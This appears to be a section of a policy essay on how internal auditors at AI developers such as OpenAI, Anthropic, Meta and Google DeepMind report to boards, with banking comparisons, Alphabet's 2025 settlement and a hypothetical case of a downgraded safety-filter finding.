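California's attorney general could also use the memorandum to hear from OpenAI's auditors. Senior members of the corporation must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The memorandum doesn't specify which senior people attend, so the office would need to ask if it wanted to meet the chief audit executive, as banking supervisors do.

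A hypothetical case shows how an appeal might go. In May 2027, a chief audit executive discovers that the chief executive has told the directors that a programme to protect the company's models from theft is complete, when staff have finished only two-thirds of it. The chief executive says he meant the first phase, and the audit committee accepts this. In June he proposes replacing the chief audit executive, and the committee is inclined to agree.

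At OpenAI, Kolter would probably have heard the finding in May. He could take her appeal to the Foundation's board, but the directors who also sit on the corporation's board should stand aside because they would be reviewing their own decision. That might leave only two or three people, too few to act for the whole board. The Foundation should therefore set up a committee in advance, made up only of directors who don't serve on the corporation's board, with authority to decide such appeals.

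At Anthropic, the trustees would learn of the dispute only if somebody told them, so her right to write to them would matter a great deal. They could question the directors they had chosen and eventually replace them. They couldn't cancel her dismissal, but a newly elected board majority could rehire her. Because that might take months, the right to appeal should also delay any dismissal until the trustees have replied.

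At Meta, the chief audit executive would have no body to appeal to. She could ask the audit committee to reconsider, and one of its members might threaten to resign publicly, but Zuckerberg could accept the resignation and find another director if he didn't mind the publicity.

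## To whom does internal audit report when the AI developer is part of a larger company?

Internal audit usually reports to the parent company's audit committee, because large companies tend to have one internal audit function for all their businesses. At Google DeepMind, this makes the auditors more independent of the lab's managers. But the directors have to divide their attention between safety problems at the lab and all the other risks at Alphabet.

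### How group internal audit works

A group is a parent company together with the companies it controls. Its chief audit executive works at the parent, answers to the parent's audit committee and plans audits of every business. In some groups, she sends a team to each business in turn. Other groups also have local audit heads, who work permanently in one business and report to her. A local head knows the business better, but she also works every day with the people she audits, which can make it harder to be impartial.

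A local head of internal audit has a local board to report to only if the business is a subsidiary, which is a separate company whose directors owe it legal duties. A division is part of a company and has a manager but no board. Even a subsidiary's board may offer little protection, since a parent that owns all the shares can appoint its own employees as directors. An auditor who took those directors a complaint about the subsidiary's chief executive would still be reporting to management.

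The IIA advises that the heads of internal audit in subsidiaries, branches and divisions should be able to talk directly to the senior managers responsible for those areas, but it doesn't mention access to a board. It also lets a charter limit internal audit to certain regions or divisions, so a parent's board could apparently leave the AI lab out of the charter without breaking the Standards.

### What banks do

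The rules for corporate groups are stricter in banking. The Basel Committee wants internal audit to cover every activity and every entity, including subsidiaries. The board of each bank in a group must either give the bank its own internal audit function or use the group's. The bank's own function answers to the bank's board and also reports to the group's head of internal audit. The board can use the group's function only if that function does enough work for the bank's directors to meet their own legal responsibilities.

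For example, a group in Paris might own a bank in Dublin that has its own internal auditors. The auditors report to the bank's audit committee and to the group's head of internal audit. If the group drops an audit of the bank's mortgages, the bank's directors will hear about it and can object, because they remain responsible for the bank's controls.

The Basel Committee doesn't specify who wins such an argument. The group's head of internal audit should set the audit strategy and the scope of audits, but should also consult the boards and follow local law. The European confederation of internal audit institutes (ECIIA, 2018) similarly makes the group's internal audit function accountable for overseeing audits throughout a banking group, unless this conflicts with local regulation or company law. Some countries have made the double reporting line compulsory. For example, the Central Bank of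 Bahrain's *Internal Audit within a Group or Holding Company Structure* (2018) changes the Basel Committee's "should" to "must".

These rules work because a supervisor licenses each bank and expects the bank's board to protect the bank, even from its parent. An AI lab has no such supervisor. A parent company could still copy the double reporting line, but it would first have to give the lab a board with some directors from outside the group.

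### DeepMind's attempt to become more independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's senior managers later spent years negotiating for more autonomy, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). They wanted an independent legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021.

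A separate structure might have given DeepMind's auditors a second board to report to, with a purpose other than Alphabet's profit. The auditors' position would not necessarily have been secure, since Alphabet would presumably still have paid for the research, the computers and the auditors themselves.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research team, to form Google DeepMind. The London company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is still a subsidiary with its own directors, but the merged unit also includes people who work for Google in California. The London directors can't order those people to hand over test logs. For internal audit, Google DeepMind is therefore closer to a division than a subsidiary.

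Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit as a senior vice president who reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026)). A unit can have a chairman without a board of directors, so Hassabis' new title doesn't give the auditors anyone else to report to.

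Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers worried that the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), an engineer said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Google disputes that power is leaving London and says the lab keeps separate leadership and research autonomy. Even if Google is right, research autonomy doesn't protect an auditor who wants to examine the lab's projects.

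### Alphabet's two committees

Under Alphabet's Audit Committee charter, the committee reviews the appointment of the head of internal audit, and its chair meets that person separately at least once a quarter. The committee also oversees internal audit's independence, performance and annual plan. The charter doesn't mention internal audit's budget or the head's removal or pay. But the charter is only a guide to the committee's main tasks, so the committee may still approve the budget and any removal, as the Standards expect.

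The audit committee's responsibility for risk seems narrower than it was. An earlier version of its charter, quoted in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' shareholder proposal *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023), included data privacy, security, and civil and human rights. The October 2025 version assigns the committee financial risks and operational and infrastructure risks, such as reliability and capacity.

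Many of the other risks went to Alphabet's new Risk and Compliance Committee. Under its charter, the committee oversees the main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, except any that another committee or the full board oversees directly. Neither charter mentions AI safety. The new committee would probably oversee the risk of a model helping someone build a weapon, but its charter doesn't mention internal audit. The committee relies on reports from management, although it can also investigate with full access to records and staff.

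The same three directors currently sit on both committees, which narrows this gap. If internal audit tells one committee about a skipped safety test, the other will know. But the board can change the members of either committee at any time. Alphabet could close the gap by requiring internal audit to send safety findings to both committees.

In 2026 Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. It won less than 4% of the vote, though the company's two founders control about half of the votes.

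### What the 2025 settlement changed

Alphabet created the new committee to settle a lawsuit; a lawyer for the defendants told the court that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit". Shareholders had sued Alphabet's directors and executives in 2021 for failing to monitor the risk that Google was breaking competition law. In *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), the shareholders' lawyers at Scott+Scott blame product decisions that made money in the short term and that nobody had referred to legal or compliance staff.

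The settlement also provided for two committees of managers, according to Insurance Journal's *Google to Spend $500M Revamping Compliance in Shareholder Settlement* (2025). One consists of senior vice presidents and reports to Pichai, and the other consists of product managers and compliance experts. These changes strengthen compliance more than internal audit.

Alphabet also promised to spend $500 million on compliance and oversight within ten years, an average of $50 million a year. Scott+Scott describe the total as nearly four times what the company had spent on regulatory readiness in the previous three years, which implies that Alphabet was already spending at least $42 million a year. The promised annual average is therefore less than 20% higher.

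The judge pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the $500 million was a total, not additional money, and asked what Alphabet had planned to spend anyway. Alphabet replied in *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the sum was a minimum and that it couldn't answer precisely because it did not track all of its compliance spending centrally.

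Alphabet agreed to preserve messages about compliance, including kinds that were previously deleted automatically. This term is less prominent but may be more useful to auditors. Employees' chats had normally disappeared after 24 hours, so if engineers had agreed in a chat to skip a safety test, an auditor who arrived two months later could not have read it. It is less clear whether Alphabet would treat such a chat as a message about compliance.

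The new committee is harder to abolish than one a board creates by choice. The court entered its final judgment in October 2025 and can still enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

### What auditors gain and lose inside a large company

The main benefit of using Alphabet's auditors is that Kavukcuoglu doesn't control their careers in the way that the head of an independent lab might control its own auditors' careers. If he refused them access to a test, Alphabet's chief audit executive could take the dispute to Pichai or the audit committee.

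Alphabet also already has an internal audit department, whereas a young AI company has to build one. Money should be less of a problem too, because an audit budget at Alphabet doesn't depend on the next funding round. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes the sale to Google as giving DeepMind a parent with the cash that OpenAI and Anthropic are still trying to raise.

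On the other hand, a group's auditors may know little about AI. A department of 200 people could have many experts on advertising revenue but only two people who understand how to test a model. The auditors would then have to rely on the lab's staff to explain the tests, which removes some of the benefit of being separate from the lab.

The parent may also want the product as much as the lab does. In August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, according to Axios. Fortune cited a benchmarking company that ranked Google's best released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab. An audit finding that delayed the next model would have been unwelcome well beyond the lab. Independent developers face the same pressure, but OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust exist partly to resist it, and Alphabet has no similar body.

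Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also develop AI mainly in divisions without their own boards, so their internal auditors would naturally report to the parent company's audit committee. At Meta, the members of that committee depend on Mark Zuckerberg's votes for their board seats. Microsoft's large minority stake in OpenAI doesn't make OpenAI part of its group, so Microsoft's internal auditors have no general authority there.

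### An example: a safety finding disappears from the group report

Suppose a group has $300 billion in annual revenue, of which its AI lab earns $600 million, or 0.2%, from outside customers. If the group did 100 audits a year and allocated them by revenue, the lab would get one every five years.

The group happens to audit the lab in 2027. On 3 May, the lab's audit head discovers that a filter meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons has been off for some business customers since February. She considers this the most serious finding of her career.

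The group rates all findings on one scale, where "high" means a possible loss of more than $1 billion. The lab could lose every outside customer without the loss reaching that figure. The harm from a biological attack could be far greater, but the auditors can't estimate the probability of an attack well enough to defend a number. Repairing the filter would cost only $2 million, so the group's audit department changes the rating to "medium".

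In June the audit committee receives a report that describes 14 high-rated findings in detail. It covers the medium-rated ones in a single line, which lists 85 as open and 90% as on schedule. The filter finding is among those on schedule, because managers have 180 days to fix a medium-rated finding, in this case until 30 October. In August the lab releases its next model with the same filter settings.

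The Standards don't require the group to rank findings by money. The IIA defines significance to include the nature of a problem as well as its size. The audit committee could therefore adopt this rule:

*If a safeguard required by the safety framework is missing, switched off or untested, the local audit head sends the full finding to the committee's chair within two working days, whatever the financial cost. Only the committee may lower its rating.*

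The chair would then read about the filter by 5 May, about three months before the release. The local head should copy the finding to the group's chief audit executive, who may add her own view but can't hold the finding back. If the two disagree about how serious it is, the committee should see both opinions. Banks already have a similar rule for disagreements between managers and the risk team.

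This rule could send the committee too many findings, especially if auditors use it to get attention for minor problems. But if the framework required 30 safeguards and auditors found a fault in a third of them each year, the chair would receive a manageable ten extra findings. A greater danger is that the lab could shorten the list of required safeguards to avoid the rule, so any removal should require the committee's approval.

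The rule also has no effect if internal audit never audits the lab, so the committee should set a minimum number of safety audits there each year, perhaps four, regardless of the lab's revenue.
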